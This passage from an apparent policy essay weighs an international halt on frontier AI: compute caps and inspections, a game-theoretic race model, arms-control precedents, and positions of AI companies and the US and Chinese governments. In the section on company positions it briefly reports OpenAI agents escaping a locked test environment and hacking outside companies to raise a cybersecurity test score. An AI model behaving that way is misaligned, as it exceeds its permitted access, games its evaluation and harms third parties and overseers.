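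Letting a few states keep building would make it harder to keep outsiders from catching up. An outsider with 1,000 smuggled H100s would need more than six years to train a model using 10^26 FLOP. If the permitted states made training three times as efficient each year and their methods leaked, after four years the outsider could train an equally capable model in about a month. The permitted states would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters, partly because of their own research.

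### Whether existing models have made training limits too weak

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Limits on training are effective because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to worry about every small cluster that could run it. Deleting the model wouldn't solve this problem, because training leaves many copies on different chips and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that none remain.

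Barnett would still let people run today's models because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. If Amodei is right that AI already speeds up the building of its successors, some current models may meet that definition, and inspectors would have to stop people from using them for banned research.

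AI companies already screen for some forbidden uses, and Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list fairly easily. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every use would be much harder. Screening also wouldn't cover models that anyone can download and run on a few of their own chips. A secret project in which AI did most of the research would employ few people who might report it, so interviews and whistleblowers would reveal less.

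This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft as written, but it doesn't show that a halt would be useless. AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and there is no public agreement on how much a shortage of chips would slow them. A hidden laboratory with a few hundred chips would presumably progress more slowly than companies with hundreds of thousands. A halt that started today might slow secret research rather than prevent it, and one that started later would be weaker. Barnett thinks new methods and dangerous models are almost impossible to take back, whereas a government that refuses inspections can later allow them. He also thinks nobody would recognise the point of no return before passing it.

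Letting only a few states build has this problem too. Those states would keep training more capable models, and any of these could leak to someone with only a few chips.

### How much certainty governments would demand

No inspection system would catch everything, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. As Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not figures from seismologists. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty the two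 countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Better science might not have settled the dispute over a full nuclear test ban. Both sides were right that a country could muffle an explosion, as opponents said, and that this would be hard to do and risky to be caught doing, as supporters said. Negotiators over AI could argue in the same way about how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find and how quickly, and anyone who wanted the talks to fail could always describe another way to cheat.

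Daley thinks AI worsens the trade-off between verification and spying. Records that show whether a data centre broke the rules may also show how fast a country could mobilise its chips, or which sites do military work. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival with more doubt and a reason to demand more access. Better AI would help inspectors spot violations, but it would also help spies learn secrets from the same records. Daley suggests designing checks that reveal only whether a country complied, and letting that country see exactly what information leaves. No one has yet proven that this would work against a determined foreign government. He also wants the two sides to test methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it took them two decades.

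A more hopeful example from the Cold War is the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union's successors carried out hundreds of inspections at each other's nuclear sites within a few years. So distrustful powers can accept intrusive checks, at least on weapons both already have in large numbers.

Daley himself considers a more modest agreement than a halt, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and keep building. Even this would require data centre records and some way to investigate suspected violations. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it. If he is right, verification is a strong reason to prefer NPT+ to a halt only while the members of NPT+ place few limits on each other.

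### Responding to violations

Detecting a violation is useful only if there is time to act. Daley points out that finding a banned training run after someone has finished and copied the model is too late to prevent it. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about three weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors with good intelligence might reach it before then. An open violation could be more urgent, because a government that expelled the inspectors and used a million H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP in about the same time.

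Outside emergencies, the MIRI draft starts with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. These might work against a country slowly collecting chips, but would probably be too slow against one three weeks from finishing a model. The United States and China could also each veto any action by the Security Council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

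The draft's last resort, sabotage or bombing, has precedents. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China, the two countries that could most easily break a halt, both have them. The draft would have members agree not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, though it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise if its data centres were bombed.

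False alarms would be another danger. If the world had 20,000 ordinary data centres and a detection system wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise 200 false alarms, perhaps for a single real violation. Governments would need to inspect a site before attacking it, and an innocent country would have good reason to let inspectors in.

NPT+ might also lead to attacks on outsiders who built in secret, but no one would have to threaten the United States or China for building. A halt adds the danger of such threats, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to threaten each other's projects even without a treaty.

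Scher and colleagues mention less violent options. The United States and China could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chip clusters, or require approval from several countries for new chips to keep working. Either might stop an open violation without bombing. Both depend on tamper-resistant hardware that engineers haven't finished developing, and armed forces may dislike relying on chips that a rival can turn off.

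The remaining response is for everyone else to start building again. This threat is more credible than a threat to bomb Beijing or California, and it would keep a violator from staying alone in the lead for long. MIRI fears that governments would respond this way if they doubted they could stop a violator in time, restarting the race the halt was supposed to end.

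## Whether the leading powers would agree to a halt and keep to it

Inspectors are no use unless the United States and China sign an agreement. Sceptics say they won't, because each does best if only the other stops. If China halts, the United States can build superintelligence first and dominate, and if China doesn't, the United States can't risk falling behind. Either way it should build, and officials in Beijing can reason the same way about Washington. Both governments might prefer a halt to a race and still end up racing, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

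Chatham House gives several reasons why neither the United States nor China would accept enforceable limits at present. The United States can already regulate its own AI companies, so it has no incentive to let a treaty constrain them. China can't accept inspectors having access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both countries also have a lot of money at stake. Private investment in AI reached $110 billion in the United States, and forecasts put China's AI investment at $98 billion in 2025. Chatham House thinks durable governance may emerge only after a crisis.

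The Chinese objection is narrower than it sounds, because inspectors can count chips or check that they are switched off without seeing a model. The American objection overlooks that Congress cannot restrain a laboratory in Hangzhou, while a halt by treaty would give the United States a way to stop work there as well as in California.

### The race as a game

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modeled the objection from incentives mathematically. They found that it holds only if governments aren't very afraid of losing control of superintelligence.

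In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or to pause. The result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one state leads the other in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it gains as much as the winner.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely, which counts as 1. Both states pay this cost, whichever of them causes it.
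- Uncertainty, σ, is how much the result depends on things other than the capability gap.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing makes a state faster, but that if it wins, there is a 15% chance its system causes a catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. They chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often around 5% but who give higher odds for a broader range of disasters.

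If s is the chance that a state's own system would be safe (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races) and s′ is the same figure for its rival, the state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

Suppose two states are evenly matched, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, and a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. Racing alone is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33, while pausing together is worth 0.5 to each state, so neither gains by breaking the pause.

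| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while the other pauses | Pause while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When the cost C is 1, the sceptics are right that a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. Evenly matched states are in it whenever C is below about 1.6.

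When C is 3, each state wants to do whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this world Trust, because both states prefer a joint pause but each fears being the only one to keep it. Trust lasts until C reaches about 8.9. Above that value, in the world called Safe Harmony, a state should pause even if its rival races.

The remaining world, Subversion, arises only when one state leads the other. Suppose the gap is 0.2, slightly more than the speed a state gains by racing while the other pauses. The follower then has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it races alone. When C is 3, the leader fears the danger enough to pause whatever the follower does, but the follower gets a slightly higher payoff by racing (0.15 instead of 0.12).

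These values of C are easier to judge as attitudes to risk. If a government that was certain to lose the race without a catastrophe could instead gamble between winning and catastrophe, it would accept up to a 38% chance of catastrophe with a C of 1.6, and up to 10% with a C of 8.9. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that officials in a close race would accept a risk of 10% or more. If they are right, evenly matched governments are not in Safe Harmony, and a halt would depend at least partly on trust.

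How much trust a pause requires also depends on C. When C is 2, a government should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is pausing too. That threshold falls to 48% when C is 3 and 20% when C is 5. So a government that is frightened enough could accept a treaty with quite poor inspections.

The thresholds also fall if winning matters less or the result is harder to predict. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefit (W of 0.7), Preemption ends at a cost of 0.8 and Safe Harmony begins at 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2 instead, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

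One state's clear lead can make a pause easier or harder to reach, depending on C. With a gap of 0.2, both states pause once C passes 3.6, and the follower doesn't have to trust the leader, because the leader would pause anyway. Evenly matched states can pause without trust only once C reaches 8.9. But if C is 3, a follower behind by 0.2 is tempted to race, whereas evenly matched states could have agreed to pause.

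Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a large lead to make limits harder to agree on, because it would be hard to offer the leader enough to give up its lead. The two papers disagree partly because the leader in the other paper's model keeps its lead if both states pause, and probably still wins.

### What the model leaves out

That last assumption is the model's biggest weakness as an argument for a halt. In the model, when both states pause, each still has a chance of winning, so one of them eventually builds superintelligence, with no risk. This is closer to careful development than to a halt, and it assumes that a pause gives researchers enough time to solve the safety problem. Under an indefinite halt, neither state would win. Such a halt could still be stable when C is 3, provided that each government valued it at more than 0.33, or a third of the way from safe defeat to safe victory, but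 a government that thought it was about to win might not value it that highly.

The model also has only two states. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more players, a pause would be worthwhile under fewer conditions. Suppose C is 3, the two great powers pause, and there is a 30% chance that a third state races and wins. The pause is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.22, to each great power. A power confident of outrunning the third state might prefer to race, which is worth up to 0.33. Both powers therefore have reason to control chips in other countries before they pause, and to worry about models that anyone can download.

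In the model, each state chooses once, and nobody verifies compliance or responds to cheating. Real governments could watch each other and restart their own programmes if they caught a violation, which would make pausing less dangerous than it appears in the table. But a state that knew it could hide a project for a year would find cheating more attractive than openly racing, since its rival would not react.

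A change of government could also end a halt. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents weigh domestic as well as international politics, on a four-year cycle. A president who feared superintelligence might sign a treaty that the next one saw as a concession to China. Roussel and colleagues also expect that, if countries decided repeatedly whether to keep pausing, pausing would stop being rational once a little more safety was worth less than the chance to get ahead, which suggests that a halt might become harder to keep as it succeeded.

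The model takes C as given and the same for both states, but in practice the outcome depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising. They cite the open letters since 2023, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. But much of their evidence about governments comes from before Donald Trump returned to office, and his administration has tried to shield the industry from regulation. Two of the seven researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. That is a reason to check their reading of the political trend against other evidence, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

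Some supporters of a halt think the risk of racing is far higher than 15%. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no country would reject a ban if it understood the threat. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them, because its leaders don't want to die. A country might gamble on superintelligence if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares think building it would be suicide.

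The model partly supports them. Two evenly matched states that pause each have a 50% chance of winning safely. If racing carried a 90% risk of catastrophe, a state that broke the pause could win safely at most 10% of the time, so it would have no reason to do so, even if catastrophe were no worse than defeat. But when C is 3, a state that expected its rival to race would still do marginally better by racing too, since catastrophe would be likely either way. A race could therefore continue even if both sides knew it would probably end in catastrophe, if neither trusted the other to stop.

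### Whether great powers have ever done this

Emery-Xu and colleagues base their doubts on history, saying there is no clear example of major powers agreeing to verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They consider three treaties that look like exceptions and conclude that none qualifies.

The great powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing biological weapons as well as possessing them. But these weapons might have harmed the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to the threat of a hydrogen bomb. The ban also suited the great powers because it denied poorer states a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The parties didn't think inspections could work, so the treaty has none, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

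The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. It was easy to verify because anyone can observe space, and it limited where states could put weapons, not which weapons they could develop. The superpowers had largely lost interest in space weapons by then, and the treaty exempted the uses that might matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it has done little to deter the major powers now that such weapons are becoming practical.

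The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the judgment that these defences would have wasted a great deal of money without changing the balance of power. The United States withdrew from the treaty when the technology began to look workable.

The pattern is fairly convincing, but it relies on hindsight about which weapons were worth having, and governments at the time were less sure. Both superpowers spent heavily on missile defence before they agreed to limit it. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme to make biological weapons, so it must have thought they were worth something. That makes the Biological Weapons Convention a better example of a great power promising to give up something it wanted, but the Soviet Union broke that promise.

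The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closer to a counterexample. It bans development, gives inspectors access to chemical plants, and applies to the United States, Russia and China on the same terms as everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues' table of ways to govern technology lists it as a precedent for international verification. The convention fails their test only because great powers had other weapons that worked at least as well.

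Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and agreed not to build or flight-test any more. Each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. But both had a substitute, since they could launch similar missiles from ships and aircraft. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

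The halt to nuclear testing may be the closest precedent. The United States, Russia and China all stopped announced test explosions in the 1990s and did not resume them for decades, although the treaty banning all tests never entered into force. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions. The halt restricted the development of weapons that have no substitute, but all three countries already had working designs, so they gave up improvements rather than the weapons themselves.

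These cases are consistent with the claim, but they show how much it depends on its conditions. Great powers have accepted intrusive inspections and bans on development, as long as they could defend themselves in some other way. Before AI, nuclear weapons may have been the only technology that was powerful, impossible to replace and dangerous enough to make a ban worth considering. The early plan to put them under international control failed, which is a bad sign for a halt, but a single failure is weak evidence that all such agreements must fail.

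The record also suggests how long an agreement might last. The limits on missile defence lasted 30 years and the ban on intermediate-range missiles 32. Either would be a long time in AI, but both are less than half the 80 years without superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares say "might well be enough."

### Whether AI is like earlier weapons

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that biological weapons were easier to give up partly because they could hurt the side that used them. Supporters of a halt say the same of superintelligence. A government that believed nobody could control superintelligence would see no use for it as a weapon, and giving it up would look much more like giving up biological weapons than nuclear ones. But leaders would have to believe this before anyone had built superintelligence, whereas Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons could do.

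Under a halt, the great powers could keep today's AI models, their cyber forces and their nuclear weapons. These would defend a country against a rival that had also stopped, though they might not defend it against a superintelligence.

Other differences make a halt harder. No large industry depended on biological weapons, while much of the economy is starting to depend on AI. Cheating is also harder to respond to. If a rival deploys a banned weapon, a government can deploy its own, but if the rival has developed a new weapon, the government needs a new research and testing programme, which takes longer. Emery-Xu and colleagues give this as one reason why a treaty that limits deployment is a poor precedent for one that limits development, as a halt on frontier AI would.

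Talks on military AI have gone slowly even though they aim at much less than a halt. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe more than ten years of discussions about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Governments agree that humans must remain responsible for the use of weapons, but by the end of 2025 they had not agreed on how to define autonomous weapons or whether new rules were necessary. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on discussing only "lethal" systems, while most states wanted to cover all autonomous weapons. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate a new instrument, a group that did not include the United States, China or Russia.

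The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons is discouraging, because negotiators over a halt would also have to define what they were banning, and each government would favour the definition that exempted its own projects. A compute threshold should at least be easier to define than an autonomous weapon. Governments may also be more willing to give up something they fear losing control of than weapons they expect to control on a battlefield.

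### What the companies want

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

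A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, counted 1,224 signatories soon after publication, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Early figures suggested that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

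The letter's signatories ask for the ability to slow down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. They disagree about what should follow. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping altogether. Soares, who runs MIRI, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of disaster was small or very large, the authorities would close it at once.

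Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) says the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day at the end of November. Anthropic's Amodei published his outline for legislation. OpenAI's Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in one respect, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of the same column. They argued for shared limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to humans, with companies having to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Companies could still build up to a threshold, but development would in effect halt there if none could prove its safeguards. Whether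 that happened would depend largely on who judged the proof.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, has criticised the companies. In September he asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). After Amodei's November essay he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*).

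Sacks has a point. OpenAI paused training without asking anyone, and a law that only rich companies could afford to obey would protect those companies from competitors. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, and competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust as one of the obstacles. So the companies could do more on their own than they have, but they probably couldn't sustain a slowdown across the industry, and they certainly couldn't bind Chinese laboratories.

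The companies' support weakens the common objection that the industry would never accept any restraint, but it doesn't show that they would accept a halt. Amodei rejects a halt outright, and a company can sincerely want the race to slow down while still expecting to win it.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States and China have resumed official talks on AI safety after a two-year break. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

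They met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi said the technology should stay under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China's official account had one line on the subject. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Thorbecke calls this the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation.

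Public statements from China express more concern about AI risks than they used to. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Thorbecke reports that a Chinese policy framework issued in September explicitly covers loss of control, and that officials plan legislation for the whole life cycle of AI. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, has said that AI systems that improve themselves will require international cooperation. Chinese companies have also begun to publish more about safety, though only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer.

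In the model's terms, these are weak signs that C is rising in Beijing. A government can talk about safety without giving much up, and a country that is slightly behind would benefit if the leader slowed down. Accepting foreign inspectors would be much stronger evidence. Thorbecke adds that Chinese officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, although she thinks the party is so obsessed with control that it has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked.

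Beijing also suspects American motives. Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips took effect on 19 November, the same day Trump rejected global rules in Shenzhen. Whatever the reason for the timing, it can't have helped persuade Beijing that an American offer to stop together would be sincere.

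People often describe all of this as support for "slowing AI down", but the positions differ a great deal.

| Who | What they support | Would frontier development stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for slowing down later | No |
| Amodei | A slower pace, set by law | No, apart from waits between models |
| Altman and Brockman | Shared limits on intelligence, with proof of safeguards at each threshold | Only at a threshold nobody could safely cross |
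| Trump | Unspecified "joint guardrails", no global regulation | No |
| Xi | Coordination on safety, and human control | No |
| Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until experts agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Yes, for superintelligence |

Ordinary Americans seem closer to the last position than their government is. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban, and it is easier to agree with a pollster than to live with the consequences of a halt, but the result suggests that an American president who wanted a halt would not necessarily lose votes.

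No government of a leading AI power has asked for a halt. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, wrote before the September summit that the United States and China weren't ready even to slow down, though they had plenty to talk about. The talks since have not proved them wrong. But a halt may not need many governments to begin. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter and works at OpenAI, thinks a deal to slow development could start with just these two countries, and that others would follow.

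## How a halt would end and who could build afterwards

Suppose the United States and China agree to a halt, every other country joins, and five years later the two of them decide it is safe to start again. They build first because they have most of the chips and experts. Brazil, after five years under the same rule as everyone else, ends up roughly where it would have been on the first day under NPT+. The five years might have made AI safer, but the halt would only have delayed unequal rights.

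*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

### Choosing a condition for restarting

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how nine treaties on weapons and the environment end. None of them ends when a stated goal is achieved. They mostly set rules for a state that wants to leave early. A halt on AI needs more than withdrawal rules, because most of its supporters expect to lift it one day.

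Finke assumes a cap on training compute like MIRI's, which governments would raise in steps. He ranks four requirements for the condition that would allow them to raise it. First, it should be accurate, holding only when the risks have really fallen, even though companies with money at stake will try to satisfy it on paper. Second, it should preserve sovereignty by leaving a way out for a government that changes its mind about AI. Third, it should be verifiable, so that rivals can't argue over whether it holds. Fourth, it should have a precedent in earlier treaties. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

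| Condition for restarting | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

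A treaty with no condition for ending it would be hard to leave. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, though all the parties can agree to end it. That guards against a hasty restart, but the halt might continue after the danger had passed. A fixed term would be easy to check, but the end date wouldn't depend on whether AI had become safe, and developers who expected the halt to lapse would spend its last months preparing to race. If the halt ended after a set period without AI incidents, anyone who wanted to prolong it could cause an incident.

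Preparedness is Finke's word for safety research plus society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition he rates high on accuracy, but deciding how much is enough is hard. He gives the example of a safeguard against misuse that testers attacked for 3,000 hours. No single tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers let anyone try, several people did so within five days. Governments that accepted the first result as proof would have raised the cap too early.

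Finke therefore recommends starting the halt first and deciding the conditions for lifting it later. The halt would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. His model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and led to binding limits two years later. Unlike the convention, Finke's proposal would impose the limits at once.

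This makes sense if people will know much more about AI safety in five years. But Finke's halt would apparently lapse if the parties agreed on nothing, so a government keen to restart could reject every proposal and wait. The MIRI draft has no end date, and its cap stays where it is until the United States and China both agree to raise it. That favours whichever of the two is more cautious or gains more from the freeze.

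A halt might also break down before its five years are up. Gan models a leader and a follower six months behind it. Both stop work, but their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have 16 times as much compute. A shorter catch-up time gives the other country less time to react, so more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 19. The agreement lasts until month 25 if both countries also commit to verified safety research, or until month 31 if the cost of monitoring is halved instead.

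All of these are well below Finke's 60 months. However, Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and assumed that compute doubles every six months during the halt. The MIRI draft would let the Council limit chip production, which would slow that growth considerably.

### Leaving early

Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. Members would need to be free to build again before this country could overtake them. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

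Four months' notice suits a state that already has data centres. If the United States gave notice, China could have its chips and staff ready by the time the restrictions ended, but Brazil would have to build first. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site, the largest kind, is 12 months. Even if Brazil matched that, and someone sold it the chips, it would begin training eight months after the United States and China. Every member would have the same right to leave, but most would gain little from using it. A year's notice would be better for Brazil and would give diplomats longer to persuade the departing state to stay. It would also give the country outside the agreement eight more months to get ahead, which is what Finke wants to prevent.

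The MIRI draft is meant to make it impossible for a state to withdraw and then race to build frontier AI. A state that withdrew would lose its large chip clusters and could still face attacks on any project it started afterwards. This would probably work against Brazil, but it is much harder to imagine anyone confiscating the United States' chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create, as North Korea's exit from the NPT showed.

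Another proposed option is to move important data centres to third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew from the agreement. If Brazil hosted some American and Chinese chips, for example, it would gain leverage over both countries. The United States and China might refuse for that reason.

### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence now has more than 71,000 signatures, according to its organiser, the Future of Life Institute. Its two conditions for lifting a ban are wide agreement among scientists that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong support from the public. The MIRI draft's conditions are more detailed, though Scher and colleagues offer them only as possibilities. They suggest waiting for

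- a field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years,
- a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence,
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

Governments could add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power.

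In the 2026 version of the draft, Scher and colleagues present it as what the Statement's ban could look like in practice, but their list of conditions leaves out public support. This matters for Brazil because public support is the only condition that could give ordinary people outside the leading countries a say. The Statement doesn't specify whose support would count. Brazilians would gain nothing from the condition if only Americans and Chinese counted. If everyone counted, opinion would have to be measured even in countries where people can't speak freely.

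A scientific consensus is somewhat easier to recognise, but it may not settle whether to end the halt. Experts could agree that alignment works and still disagree about whether superintelligence would lead to a dictatorship. Finke expects governments to resist leaving the decision to a council of experts, whose priorities and risk tolerance may differ from their own. Consensus may also take a long time to reach. Barnett and Scher would lift a halt when humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. They write that researchers don't yet have even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that point, and that a halt should last as long as necessary, even for centuries.

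None of these conditions determines who may build once the halt ends. If governments abolished the cap, the countries with the most chips would pull ahead at once. Raising it in steps, as Finke suggests, would be much better for everyone else. A training run of 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's present limit, would take 1,000 H100s about eight months at half of full speed. Those chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which Brazil could easily afford. Reaching a cap of 10^27 in the same eight months would take 100,000 H100s, which would cost about $3 billion. Brazil could therefore keep up for the first few steps, and the United States could not use its extra chips to train anything larger.

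However, the United States and China can amend the MIRI draft without any other member's consent, so the procedure would allow them to raise the cap only for their own countries. That would turn a universal halt into an exclusive regime.

### One project for everyone

Some proposals would avoid choosing which countries could build by allowing only one project, owned by many countries. Finke sees a problem with making such a project a condition for ending a halt, because any state whose membership was required could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

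*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes creating a single international laboratory to try to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and, at the same time, banning everyone else from training models above a limit, for which it suggests 10^24 FLOP. AGI usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The laboratory would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones and would move on to more capable ones only after proving these systems safe. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for new discoveries.

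With no rivals, this laboratory would have less reason to hurry than the members of NPT+, and there would be one builder to worry about instead of several. This arrangement would therefore probably be safer than NPT+, but less safe than a halt without exceptions, because one laboratory can still make a fatal mistake.

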